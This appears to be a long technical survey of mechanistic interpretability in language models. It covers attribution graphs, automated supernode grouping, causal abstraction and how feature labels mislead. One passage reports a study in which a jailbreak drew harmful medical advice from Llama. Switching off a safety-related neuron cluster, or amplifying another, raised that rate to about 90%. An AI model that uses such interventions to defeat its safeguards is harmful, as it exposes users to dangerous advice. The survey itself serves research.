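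Nobody could remember what hundreds of features represent, so the interface shows text examples and promoted tokens for whichever feature the analyst is looking at. How much this helps depends on the quality of the display. For addition, the researchers added a plot of every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, marking the pairs on which the feature was active. A feature that depends on the sum appears as diagonal lines, and one that depends on the last digits of the two numbers appears as a grid. The plots show exactly what each feature does on these problems, whereas the researchers had made numerous mistakes when they relied on text examples alone. Few other subjects have a complete set of inputs that is small enough to plot.

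Readers need practice to use all this, as people did with matrices in Ren and colleagues' experiment. How well a person follows their first few graphs is therefore a poor guide to how much they could eventually follow.

People can keep only a few connected parts in mind, and can take in at most a few dozen at a glance. But they can work through a much larger structure, as mathematicians work through long proofs, if each step involves only a few parts and they can record the result before moving on. Whether this is possible depends on the circuit as well as the reader.

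People can also use overviews of large networks, but these leave out the details. Yoghourdjian's doctoral thesis, *All Diagrams Neat and Beautiful, All Networks Great and Small* (2018), tested a summary view that shows how the parts of a network connect while hiding individual nodes and edges. People could use it efficiently for overview tasks, even on very large networks. A circuit analyst needs an overview to see which mechanisms are at work, and the hidden details to check whether a particular feature does what the explanation claims.

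Following one path at a time has the opposite weakness, because a single path may carry very little of the computation. To measure influence, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale those entering each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is then the product of its edges. Suppose the analyst starts at the output and follows the strongest edge back three times, and each edge supplies 30% of the input to the node it enters. The strength of the path is

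$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.027$$

The analyst has found a clear chain of steps that accounts for less than 3% of the influence on the output. The software can add up the influence of all paths at once and rank the nodes by their total influence, which is how the pruning algorithm decides what to keep. But the ranking doesn't show how the nodes work together. Grouping features into supernodes can help if many of the remaining paths run through similar features. If each supernode supplies 80% of the input to the next, a three-step path between supernodes has a strength of about 0.51, and a person can follow it as easily as the original chain.

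## Grouping features into supernodes

A path between supernodes can account for much more of a computation than a path between single features, but only if the features in each supernode belong together. In the first published graphs, analysts grouped the features by hand. In 2026, two research teams released programs that group them by fixed rules, so researchers can now measure how good the groups are and what they leave out.

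### What belongs in a supernode

A supernode is a group of nodes that an analyst treats as one on a given prompt. Each member is a feature at a particular token position, so the same feature can belong to different supernodes at different positions.

Ameisen and colleagues explain grouping with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". They merged three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Later in the graph, six features that promote a D in the right place form the supernode "say D_", while "say _A", the supernode for the next letter, has only one feature. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" supernode weakened another, "say DA_", as expected from the diagram.

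Group size affects the results of these interventions. Reversing the activity of "say _A" barely changed the model's answer, and the researchers had to make the intervention five times as strong to see an effect. They attributed this partly to the group having only one feature. A weak response can therefore mean that a group is small, even if the step it represents matters.

An analyst creates a supernode by grouping features for one prompt, while training fixes the features themselves for all prompts. A supernode is therefore different from a module, which is a part of the model that does the same job on many inputs. It also differs from a cluster of similar vectors. Features with similar decoder vectors write similar information to the residual stream, but an analyst may group features that have little in common beyond the prompt. To explain how the model identifies the sport Michael Jordan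 plays, Ameisen and colleagues put features for the name "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities into one supernode, along with a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan".

The researchers group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make. They generally want the features in a group to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by their connections in the graph, but "no automated method was sufficient" for all the groupings they needed. They call the process somewhat subjective, and two analysts may well group the same graph differently. They did not measure the quality of their groups and left readers to judge whether the groups made sense.

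Once the groups exist, software computes the edges between them. For a source group $S$ and a target group $T$, the edge is a weighted average:

$$A_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} e_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{s \to t}}{\sum_{t \in T} e_t}$$

Here $A'_{s \to t}$ is the share of feature $t$'s input that comes from feature $s$, and $e_t$ is the share that comes from outside $t$'s own group. Suppose one target feature gets all its input from outside the group, including 60% from $S$. Another gets only 20% from outside, including 10% from $S$, because most of its input comes from the first feature. A plain average would give an edge of 0.35, but the weighted average gives $(1 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1)/1.2$, or about 0.52, because it gives more weight to the features through which information enters the group.

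### Grouping by what features respond to and promote

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the process from tracing the graph to writing the labels. They worked with a model's own MLP neurons, though the method also accepts transcoder features. It begins by giving each neuron an attribution profile, which has two parts. One records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activity, and the other records how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token:

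$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial m}$$

In these formulas, $m$ is the neuron's activity, $x_i$ is the vector for input token $i$, and $\ell_j$ is the logit of candidate token $j$. Each derivative measures how much one quantity changes per unit of change in another. A neuron that detects "Dallas" and helps produce "Austin" would have a large attribution at "Dallas" and a large contribution to "Austin".

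Arora and colleagues argue that analysts miss influences from further away because they usually rely on nearby text and directly promoted tokens. They sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers.

ADAG then compares every pair of neurons. It measures how similar their attributions are ($a$) and how similar their contributions are ($c$), sets negative similarities to zero, and takes the harmonic mean:

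$$S = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

The harmonic mean is high only if both numbers are high. If two neurons respond to nearly the same tokens ($a = 0.9$) but have different effects ($c = 0.1$), the ordinary mean of $a$ and $c$ is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If the neurons push the answer in opposite directions, $c$ and $S$ are both zero. The program averages these scores over all the prompts in which both neurons appear.

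Spectral clustering then treats the scores as link strengths in a network, uses the network's eigenvectors to place strongly linked neurons close together, and divides the neurons into $k$ clusters. The researchers still chose $k$ by hand, using 64 clusters for questions about state capitals and 20 for a study of medical advice.

To compare clustering methods, they measured how unequal the clusters were in size, how well separated they were, and how many pairs of neurons in the same cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output. With 64 clusters on the capitals questions, the results were:

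| Method | Variation in size (lower is better) | Separation, from −1 to 1 (higher is better) | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG, harmonic mean | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| ADAG, ordinary mean | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| K-means on the profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Ward clustering on the profiles | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |

Standard methods put most neurons into a few huge clusters that mixed opposite effects, which may help explain why Ameisen and colleagues had so little success with such methods. ADAG did much better, but its separation of 0.19 is still low, so many neurons could plausibly belong to more than one cluster. The figure for opposing pairs is also less impressive than it looks, because the harmonic mean rules out most such pairs by design and the measure leaves out pairs that have opposite effects on only some of the possible answers.

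Language models write the labels. An explainer model is given a group's average profile and proposes a description. A simulator model then predicts the profile from the description alone, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles. Arora and colleagues tested this on eight groups that people had already selected for the Dallas question, and compared the results with an expert's descriptions. The machine descriptions of what each group responds to scored 0.77 on average, and the expert's scored 0.78. The machine descriptions of what each group promotes scored 0.81, and the expert's scored 0.65. But each machine description was the highest-scoring of 20 generated for its group, an advantage the expert apparently did not have.

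On the full task, switching off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas". Most other clusters had little effect, and many had labels about other states, such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids". Even the simplified diagram showed only the 50 strongest edges between clusters. A reader who found 1,000 neurons too many may not find 64 clusters much easier to understand, and producing fewer clusters requires merging neurons that are less alike.

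The researchers also studied a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its training was meant to prevent. This one led Llama to give harmful medical advice in 28% of their tests. Switching off a cluster of 13 neurons that steered the model towards safety raised this rate to 88%. Doubling the activity of another cluster, which responded to a word of complaint in the prompt, raised it to 90%. Both changes also produced more incoherent answers.

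These results show that the clusters affected the model's behavior, but some of the labels were misleading. Switching off "medication safety deflection", one of the five clusters listed, cut the rate of harmful advice to zero, although the label implies that the rate should have risen. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" should have lowered the rate, but it doubled it to 56%. The labels describe gradient-based estimates of how the input tokens affect the neurons and how the neurons affect the next token, and apparently don't always predict what happens over a whole answer.

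### Grouping by probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo group features by testing them on new text. Their program keeps the features that account for 95% of the influence in a graph. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short sentences about them, called probe prompts. For the Dallas question, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The program records where each feature is most active in each probe and summarises the results in a few numbers called an activation signature.

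One feature in the Dallas graph shows why the probes help. On the original prompt it peaks at the word "is", so it looks like a detector for that word. On the probes it also peaks at "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital". The program therefore classifies it as a feature that promotes "capital" and names it "Say (capital)".

Fixed thresholds turn each signature into a role. The program tries the rules in order and applies the first that fits:

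| Role | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Detector for one word | Peaks on the same word in at least 80% of probes, and on no other |
| Promotes a word ("Say X") | Peaks much more strongly on function words such as "is" than on content words, and sits in layer 7 or later |
| Relationship | Active across much of the text, with no sharp peak |
| Concept | Most remaining features, typically those that peak on several related content words |

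Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Anyone can see which threshold determined a feature's role and change that threshold. Moving each of the main thresholds by 10% changed the roles of no more than 1.5% of features. The number of roles is more arbitrary. When the researchers used standard algorithms to group about 8,000 features by the same measurements, the preferred number of groups was between 8 and 13. Like ADAG's number of clusters, the choice of four roles depends on how much detail to keep. The program uses the same four roles for every graph, whereas an analyst would decide again for each one.

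The Dallas graph had 1,182 features, and the program put 458 of them into eight supernodes. In this summary, the grouped features supplied 83% of the input to its nodes, weighted by influence, and carried 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output. A human-made summary of the same graph put 21 features into five supernodes, which supplied 70% of the input and carried 30% of the influence. The automated groups captured more of the graph, but each label stood for 57 features on average.

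To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma-2-2B give the answer to a different question. They suppressed the supernodes for one item, such as Dallas, Texas and Austin, and activated those for another. In all they ran 44,596 of these entity swaps, although the conference abstract, which Birardi and Paulo titled *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, gives the number as 45,596. They compared the supernodes with random features from the same layers and with the most influential features in the graph:

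| Subject | Pairs | Supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The supernodes clearly beat both alternatives on the first three subjects. For painters, the comparison with the most influential features covered only 56 pairs and was inconclusive.

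The success rates are generous because a pair counts as a success if any of seven combinations of supernodes works at any of several strengths. With all the supernodes at one standard strength, the rate was 31.4% for capitals and 6.7% for books. Leaving out the supernodes for the item named in the question usually helped, which makes sense if those features represent the input and the others represent the upcoming output.

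For swaps towards Dallas from the other 49 states, the automated supernodes worked for 40 states and the human ones for 38. When the researchers shuffled the labels on the human supernodes and allowed the same seven combinations, none of the swaps worked, so extra attempts alone don't explain the results. In an early run, the 200 most influential features worked for 82% of the states, but only because the software was sorting them by the program's own labels. Without the labels, the figure fell to 2%. Knowing which features belong together evidently matters more than knowing which are the most influential. The human groups used 4 features per swap on average, against 97 for the program, so a careful person can still find a much smaller set that works.

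The experiment also showed that suppression is a weak test of a supernode. Suppressing and activating random features removed the original answer in 83% of swaps between states, compared with 93% for the labelled groups. On the other three subjects, random features removed it more often than the labelled groups. Almost any large disturbance can stop a model from saying "Austin", but few will make it say "Sacramento". Many published experiments only suppress a supernode and show that the answer changes, which is weak evidence that the label is right.

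Names can also hide differences within a group. In one failed swap, the researchers activated only the supernode for the company Oculus, hoping to get the name of its founder, Palmer Luckey. The most likely next word became "Rift", from the name of the company's headset, so the group seemed to represent the product. All the tests used simple two-step facts in English and one small model, so it isn't clear whether four roles would be enough for code or conversation.

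### Summaries at several levels

A reader who can follow eight supernodes may still want to look inside one of them, and then inside its parts. Ameisen and colleagues think this will require features at several levels of generality. Current transcoders produce a flat list, with no general feature above the specific ones. Specific features can also replace a general feature in the cases they cover, a problem known as absorption. For example, a feature might represent US cities except New York and Los Angeles, which have features of their own.

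Most work on nested features uses sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct the activity they read instead of predicting an MLP's output. Matryoshka autoencoders train small sets of features inside larger ones, so the small sets have to capture the general concepts. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes a test on artificial data in which specific features could occur only together with their general parents. The specific features absorbed their parents in ordinary autoencoders, and did so less in nested ones. The autoencoder in *Digging Deeper* (2026) enforces the hierarchy by letting a specific feature contribute only when its parent is active.

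Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, point out that earlier methods identified parent features only by when features were active, so a feature active on nearly all English text could count as the parent of a feature for Texas. Their method also requires a parent and child to be linked in how they reconstruct the model's activity, and it found more genuine parent-child pairs.

A feature hierarchy learned in training could save analysts from merging dozens of slightly different features for the same word. It probably wouldn't replace supernodes, because the useful grouping depends on the prompt. A hierarchy based on meaning would place "digital" near "electronic", but in a prompt that requires an acronym, "digital" belongs with other words that start with D.

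Another kind of summary combines graphs from many prompts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) does this for a single fact phrased in several ways. It adds up each feature's score across token positions, since the positions change with the wording, and discards features that move up on some phrasings and down on others. It then combines the scores $\Phi(p)$ from $m$ phrasings with a power mean:

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p}\Phi(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

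The choice of $\rho$ determines which features look important. Suppose one feature scores 4 on each of three phrasings, and another scores 12 on one and 0 on the others. The first feature's combined score is 4 whether $\rho$ is 1/2 or 2, but the second's rises from about 1.3 to about 6.9. Both have an ordinary average of 4, so reporting only that average would hide the difference.

Supernodes are harder to combine, because the same feature can be in different supernodes in different graphs. Birardi and Paulo compared the graphs for Dallas and Oakland and found 15 features that their program put in "Say (Austin)" for one and "Say (Sacramento)" for the other. These features probably promote capitals or place names more generally, which neither label conveys. Across all the states, 77% of the features shared by two graphs stayed in the same supernode. For books, only 48% did, perhaps partly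 because the program handled literary names badly.

ADAG traced the circuits for 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four graphics processors, so computing time is not the main obstacle to combining graphs. Ameisen and colleagues tried to do without individual prompts by calculating how strongly each feature's output matches the pattern another feature detects. These "global weights" are the same for every prompt, but many of the largest connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect. The connections made sense when the researchers looked only at features used in addition. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" fed features that promote numbers ending in 5. The researchers found the connections hard to understand for most other subjects.

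### Recurring patterns

Biologists faced a similar problem with the networks through which genes control one another, and looked for motifs, which are small, recurring patterns of connection. *An information-theoretic perspective on feed-forward loop abundances in transcriptional networks* (2026) describes one of the best known, the feed-forward loop, in which X affects Z both directly and through Y. Each of the three connections can be positive or negative, which gives eight types. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) calls a loop coherent if both routes push Z in the same direction and incoherent if they push it in opposite directions.

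Lindsey and colleagues noticed coherent feed-forward loops in their graphs. In the Dallas example, the "Dallas" features support "Austin" both directly and through "Texas". An analyst who recognises the pattern can treat three nodes and three edges as one unit.

Counting motifs is easy to automate, but the raw counts mean little. Edges in an attribution graph only run forwards, so if 30 nodes sit in different layers and every possible edge exists, any three of them form a feed-forward loop, for a total of 4,060. Motif analysis therefore compares the real count $N$ with counts from many randomised networks that keep basic properties of the original, such as the number of edges at each node and the order of the layers:

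$$z = \frac{N - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the randomised counts. If the real graph has 500 loops and the randomised graphs average 300 with a standard deviation of 20, then $z$ is 10, far more than chance would produce.

A common motif may have no special function. In biology, some patterns may be common because of how networks evolved, not because they are useful. Motifs also can't replace labels because they leave out what the nodes represent, so a loop that recalls a capital and one that triggers a refusal can look identical. They may still help analysts compare graphs or spot unusual ones.

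### When a summary is a valid abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction provides a standard for judging all these summaries. It treats both the model and the summary as systems of causes and effects. Roughly, the summary is valid if changing something in the model and then summarising the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the summary.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) breaks this kind of simplification into three operations: leaving variables out, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. Analysts take similar steps when they prune nodes, merge features into supernodes, and describe a supernode as "active" even though its features can have many levels of activity. Any of these steps can make the summary's predictions wrong.

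The usual test of a summary is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the model on one input, copies part of its internal activity into a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the summary predicts. For example, if the researcher replaces the "Texas" supernode's activity in the Dallas prompt with activity from the Oakland prompt, the answer should become "Sacramento". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers can measure the quality of an approximate abstraction by the share of swaps in which the model and the summary agree.

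Birardi and Paulo did similar swaps, but they multiplied the features' activity, often several times over, instead of copying naturally occurring values. Their results show that a supernode can push the model towards an answer, but are weaker evidence that it captures what the model does when the features are active at normal strength.

Merging features with opposite effects is an easy way to fail this test. Suppose two features are both active at the word "Dallas". Feature A has a weight of +1 onto "say Austin" and feature B has a weight of −1. An analyst who looks only at what they respond to merges them into a "Dallas" supernode and measures it by total activity:

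| | Activity of A | Activity of B | Activity of the supernode | Effect on "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | +1 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | −1 |

On prompt 1, the diagram shows a weak positive edge of 1, which an analyst might well prune, although it combines two strong influences that nearly cancel. Suppressing the whole supernode would lower the input to "say Austin" by only 1, but suppressing A alone would lower it by 4, and suppressing B alone would raise it by 3. On prompt 2, the supernode is equally active but has the opposite effect, so no rule based on its activity could predict both results.

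If two features have weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ and a total activity of $T$, their combined effect can lie anywhere between $w_A T$ and $w_B T$. In this example, the range is −7 to +7. With weights of 1 and 0.8, it would be only 5.6 to 7, and the supernode would be a reasonable approximation. Ameisen and colleagues' rule about signs is helpful but not sufficient, because features with the same sign can still make a poor group if their weights are very different.

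ADAG's harmonic mean helps prevent this mistake. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses a language model to group features and instructs it to keep "X", "say X" and "suppress X" apart. On the capitals task, ADAG isolated a cluster that suppressed the names of southern capitals, and switching it off raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%. Keeping such groups separate makes the summary more accurate but gives the reader more nodes to follow.

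## Subjective choices in labels and groupings

When Lindsey and colleagues call their published diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications", the word "subjective" could refer to any of three problems.

A label can be too vague. In the Dallas graph, one of the features labelled "Texas" responds to text about law and government in Texas. The label is true, but it leaves out what distinguishes this feature from the other Texas features.

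Analysts can also disagree about whether a pattern exists. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had pairs of people judge whether ten sentences shared a pattern. When the sentences were chosen at random, the two people gave different answers 38% of the time.

Several explanations can also fit the same evidence equally well. If a model has two routes to "Austin" and either is enough alone, one analyst can explain the answer by the first route and another by the second, and both explanations will predict the output correctly.

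More precise descriptions remove vagueness, and shared rules reduce disagreement between analysts. Neither helps when several explanations fit the evidence, because two careful analysts could agree on one precise explanation and both overlook an equally good alternative. Analysts need new experiments to tell the alternatives apart.

### How a label goes wrong

An analyst labels a feature mainly by reading the passages where it is most active and looking for what they have in common. Software finds these passages by running the model on a large collection of text. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from a machine-written label but generally found human labels more reliable.

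The passages that activate a feature may have several things in common, and the analyst can label the feature after the wrong one. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Both labels fitted the examples, because the next number always ended in 5. The labels differ on a problem such as 17 + 28, where the sum ends in 5 but the inputs end in 7 and 8. The researchers found such mistakes using plots of every two-digit addition problem.

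A label based on where a feature is active can say the opposite of what the feature does. Lindsey and colleagues often found features in late layers that are active just before a particular word but make that word less likely. One of them is active where "Austin" is the likely next word, and lowers its probability. An analyst who looked only at the passages where this feature is active would probably label it "say Austin". The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence.

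The examples that activate a feature most strongly may be a poor guide to what it does at lower levels of activity. Ameisen and colleagues note that weak activations are often polysemantic, so a feature that responds strongly to one subject may respond weakly to several unrelated ones. If the feature is only weakly active on the prompt under study, a label based on its strongest activations describes conditions that don't apply to that prompt.

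The Texas-law feature presents a different difficulty because its meaning is clear but has two parts, Texas and law. On the Dallas prompt, only the connection with Texas matters, so "Texas" is a reasonable label. On a question about Texas courts, the connection with law could matter more. An analyst who reused the label "Texas" there would miss that connection, while one who labelled the feature "law" might leave it out of the Texas group. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their labels are "very rough interpretations and miss considerable detail".

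### The interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that a misleading label can be convincing. They found the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, it responded most to sentences that began with a date and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, it responded most to descriptions of people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Each collection suggested a clear label that was unrelated to the other two.

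To find out how common this was, the team used four text collections and three kinds of ten-sentence set. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron. Others contained the top sentences for a random direction, meaning a random mixture of all the neurons. The rest were random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing which kind it was:

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
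|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

People found far fewer patterns in random sentences, so the patterns were not purely imagined. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern was not evidence that a neuron was a meaningful unit. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

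Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to how BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and share a subject. Each text collection also occupies its own region, so the same direction picks out different groups of sentences in different collections. Some directions did have a stable meaning. For about 2% of neuron-word pairs, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer in all four collections as the neuron's activity rose.

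These figures for BERT neurons don't carry over directly to transcoder features, which are trained to be active on only a little text. Ameisen and colleagues also took the precautions of drawing their displays from four public datasets and including passages where the feature is less active. The strongest examples could still all come from one dataset, and an analyst in a hurry will read those first.

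Later researchers found that interventions can produce illusions too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews such failures, including a 2023 result from Makelov and colleagues. They showed that replacing part of a model's activity can switch on a normally dormant pathway. The output then changes as predicted, although the model doesn't usually work that way. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts the reply by Wu and colleagues, who argued that such an explanation is still useful because it lets people predict and control the model. Whether prediction and control are enough depends on the purpose of the explanation.

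### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation can meet the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability. They chose networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is on.

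The researchers first searched for circuits by testing every possible sub-network with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activity of its neurons. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two logical formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that could be carrying out the steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions, which swap activity between runs, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. An explanation can therefore score perfectly on this test without being the only one that does.

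One neuron in another XOR network can be validly read in two ways. Its activity was highest with both inputs off, lower with one on, and lowest with both on. If an analyst counts any activity above −0.003 as "on", the neuron detects "not both inputs", but with a cut-off of 0.321 it detects "neither input". Each cut-off led to 12 complete and consistent explanations of the same circuit. An analyst who describes a supernode as "active" or "inactive" makes a similar choice.

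The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for formulas rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading. Preferring the simplest explanation still left many to choose from.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the conflict. In one network, four formulas fitted, but two were logically the same: "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". The researchers read them from the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped. Training a network on more gates at once, up to about four, also reduced the number of explanations for each. Language models learn a great many tasks, so they may have less room for alternatives than a network trained only on XOR. However, in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones,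 the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why.

The limits of human comprehension can't have caused these results, because a person can easily keep track of a six-neuron network and a computer did the searching. A machine reading a circuit would face the same choice of explanations.

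*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an even smaller example, in which more experiments do settle the question. Nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either node is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

The output still equals $X$ if a researcher keeps $A$ and sets $B$ to 0, or keeps $B$ and sets $A$ to 0. These results fit "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it". Preferring simpler explanations would rule out only the last, which is the correct one. If the researcher instead leaves $X$ at 0 and sets $A$ to 1, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation that only $B$ matters. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the explanation that only $A$ matters, so only "both do it" remains.

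If $Y$ were a dangerous behaviour, an engineer who believed that only $A$ mattered would remove $A$ and find that nothing had changed. Attribution graphs make this mistake less likely because the software calculates every edge instead of looking for the smallest circuit that works. The Dallas graph, for example, included both the two-step route and the shortcut. But an analyst can still drop one of the routes when simplifying the graph, and in a large model nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal the omission.

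### Findings in untrained networks

The dead salmon of the title comes from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put it in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so a few passed the significance threshold by chance.

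Interpretability researchers can use a network with random weights as a control. Such a network has learned nothing, so any meaningful mechanism a method finds in it cannot have come from training. If the method finds equally good mechanisms in a trained network, they are not evidence of what training produced. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders extract apparently interpretable features from untrained transformers.

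The paper proposes a test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised copies, and score each result. If $k$ of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

A small $p$ means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The team tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the network. A random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so a probe can still use clues from the words themselves. The probes had found information about sentiment, but it needn't have been something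 BERT computed.

Other findings held up in a comparison with randomised models, which shows how much of a finding is due to training. For the small language model Pythia-160M, probes predicted the location of places from their names. Much of this information was already present in the vectors for the words, but by the last layers the trained model clearly did better than the randomised ones.

A set of features with sensible labels may not mean much if an untrained network would yield one too. This argument applies less to the best interventions. In one experiment, replacing a model's Texas features with California ones makes it answer "Sacramento". An untrained network hasn't learned state capitals, so it couldn't produce a comparable result.

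### Fixing labels before interventions

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they intervened. This ruled out an obvious kind of cheating, in which an analyst labels a group of features "Texas" only after seeing that it affects "Austin".

Other choices remained open. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried an intervention at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Suppose that a wrong label has a 5% chance of passing at any one layer and that the analyst tries ten. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

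$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%. Choosing one layer and one intervention strength in advance would bring it down to 5%.

Some of the checks were also bound to succeed. Lindsey and colleagues held the altered activity in place up to a chosen layer, so any effects on features before that layer had to match the direct effects in the graph. They point this out and treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

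Even with everything fixed in advance, a vague label can pass a test too easily. Whether the features are labeled "Texas", "Texas law" or "southern states", suppressing them should make "Austin" less likely. To choose between these labels, an analyst needs a test where they lead to different predictions, such as a prompt about a different southern state.

### Blind labelling and agreement between analysts

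An analyst who knows that the prompt is about Dallas and the answer is "Austin" will be quick to interpret a feature as representing Texas. Labelling features without seeing the prompt would remove this influence. Bolukbasi and colleagues similarly hid which sentences were random, and learned how often people find patterns in random sentences.

Hiding the prompt from analysts works better for labeling features than for grouping them. An analyst who hadn't seen the prompt might describe the Texas-law feature more accurately, but couldn't know that its connection to law was irrelevant there. Grouping depends on the role a feature plays on the prompt, so the analyst has to see the prompt to group features.

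Anthropic's two papers give no score for agreement between analysts reading the same graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* compares a machine's groupings with human ones, so it does not show whether two people would agree with each other.

Any such score has to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two analysts each divide the same 20 features into five groups of four at random. For any two features, they will agree about 73% of the time on whether the pair belongs together, mostly because both keep the pair apart. A standard correction is

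$$\pi = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

From Bolukbasi and colleagues' counts, agreement between the two people, corrected for chance, works out to 0.70 for neurons, 0.14 for random sentences and −0.10 for random directions. For random directions, they agreed 82% of the time, but they found patterns so often that they would have agreed 83% of the time by chance. Individual habits may also matter, as one person recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets and another recorded 40 in 25, though they did not all judge the same sets.

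Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy. People agreed on 92% of the neuron sets, but the patterns changed when the text changed. Two analysts who see the same unrepresentative examples can easily make the same mistake.

### Comparing groups with random ones

Comparing a supernode with random features from the same layers, as Birardi and Paulo did, shows whether the chosen features matter more than others, but not whether the analyst grouped them correctly.

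To test whether the grouping matters, a researcher can keep the same features and shuffle them among the groups, leaving the group sizes unchanged. If the shuffled groups predict the results of interventions as well as the analyst's groups do, the analyst's divisions add nothing. The formula for randomised networks applies here too, so 20 shufflings are enough to reach a $p$ just under 0.05. In a similar check, Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels on the human-made Dallas supernodes, and none of the swaps worked. This is good evidence that those groups captured something real, but it covers only one graph, and a different set of groups might also have passed.

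## Faithful explanations and simple ones

Even well-tested supernodes can add up to a poor explanation. They may cover only a small part of the computation, or they may describe a replacement model that works differently from the original. Three other properties of an explanation are easy to confuse with faithfulness, its match to the computation the model performs:

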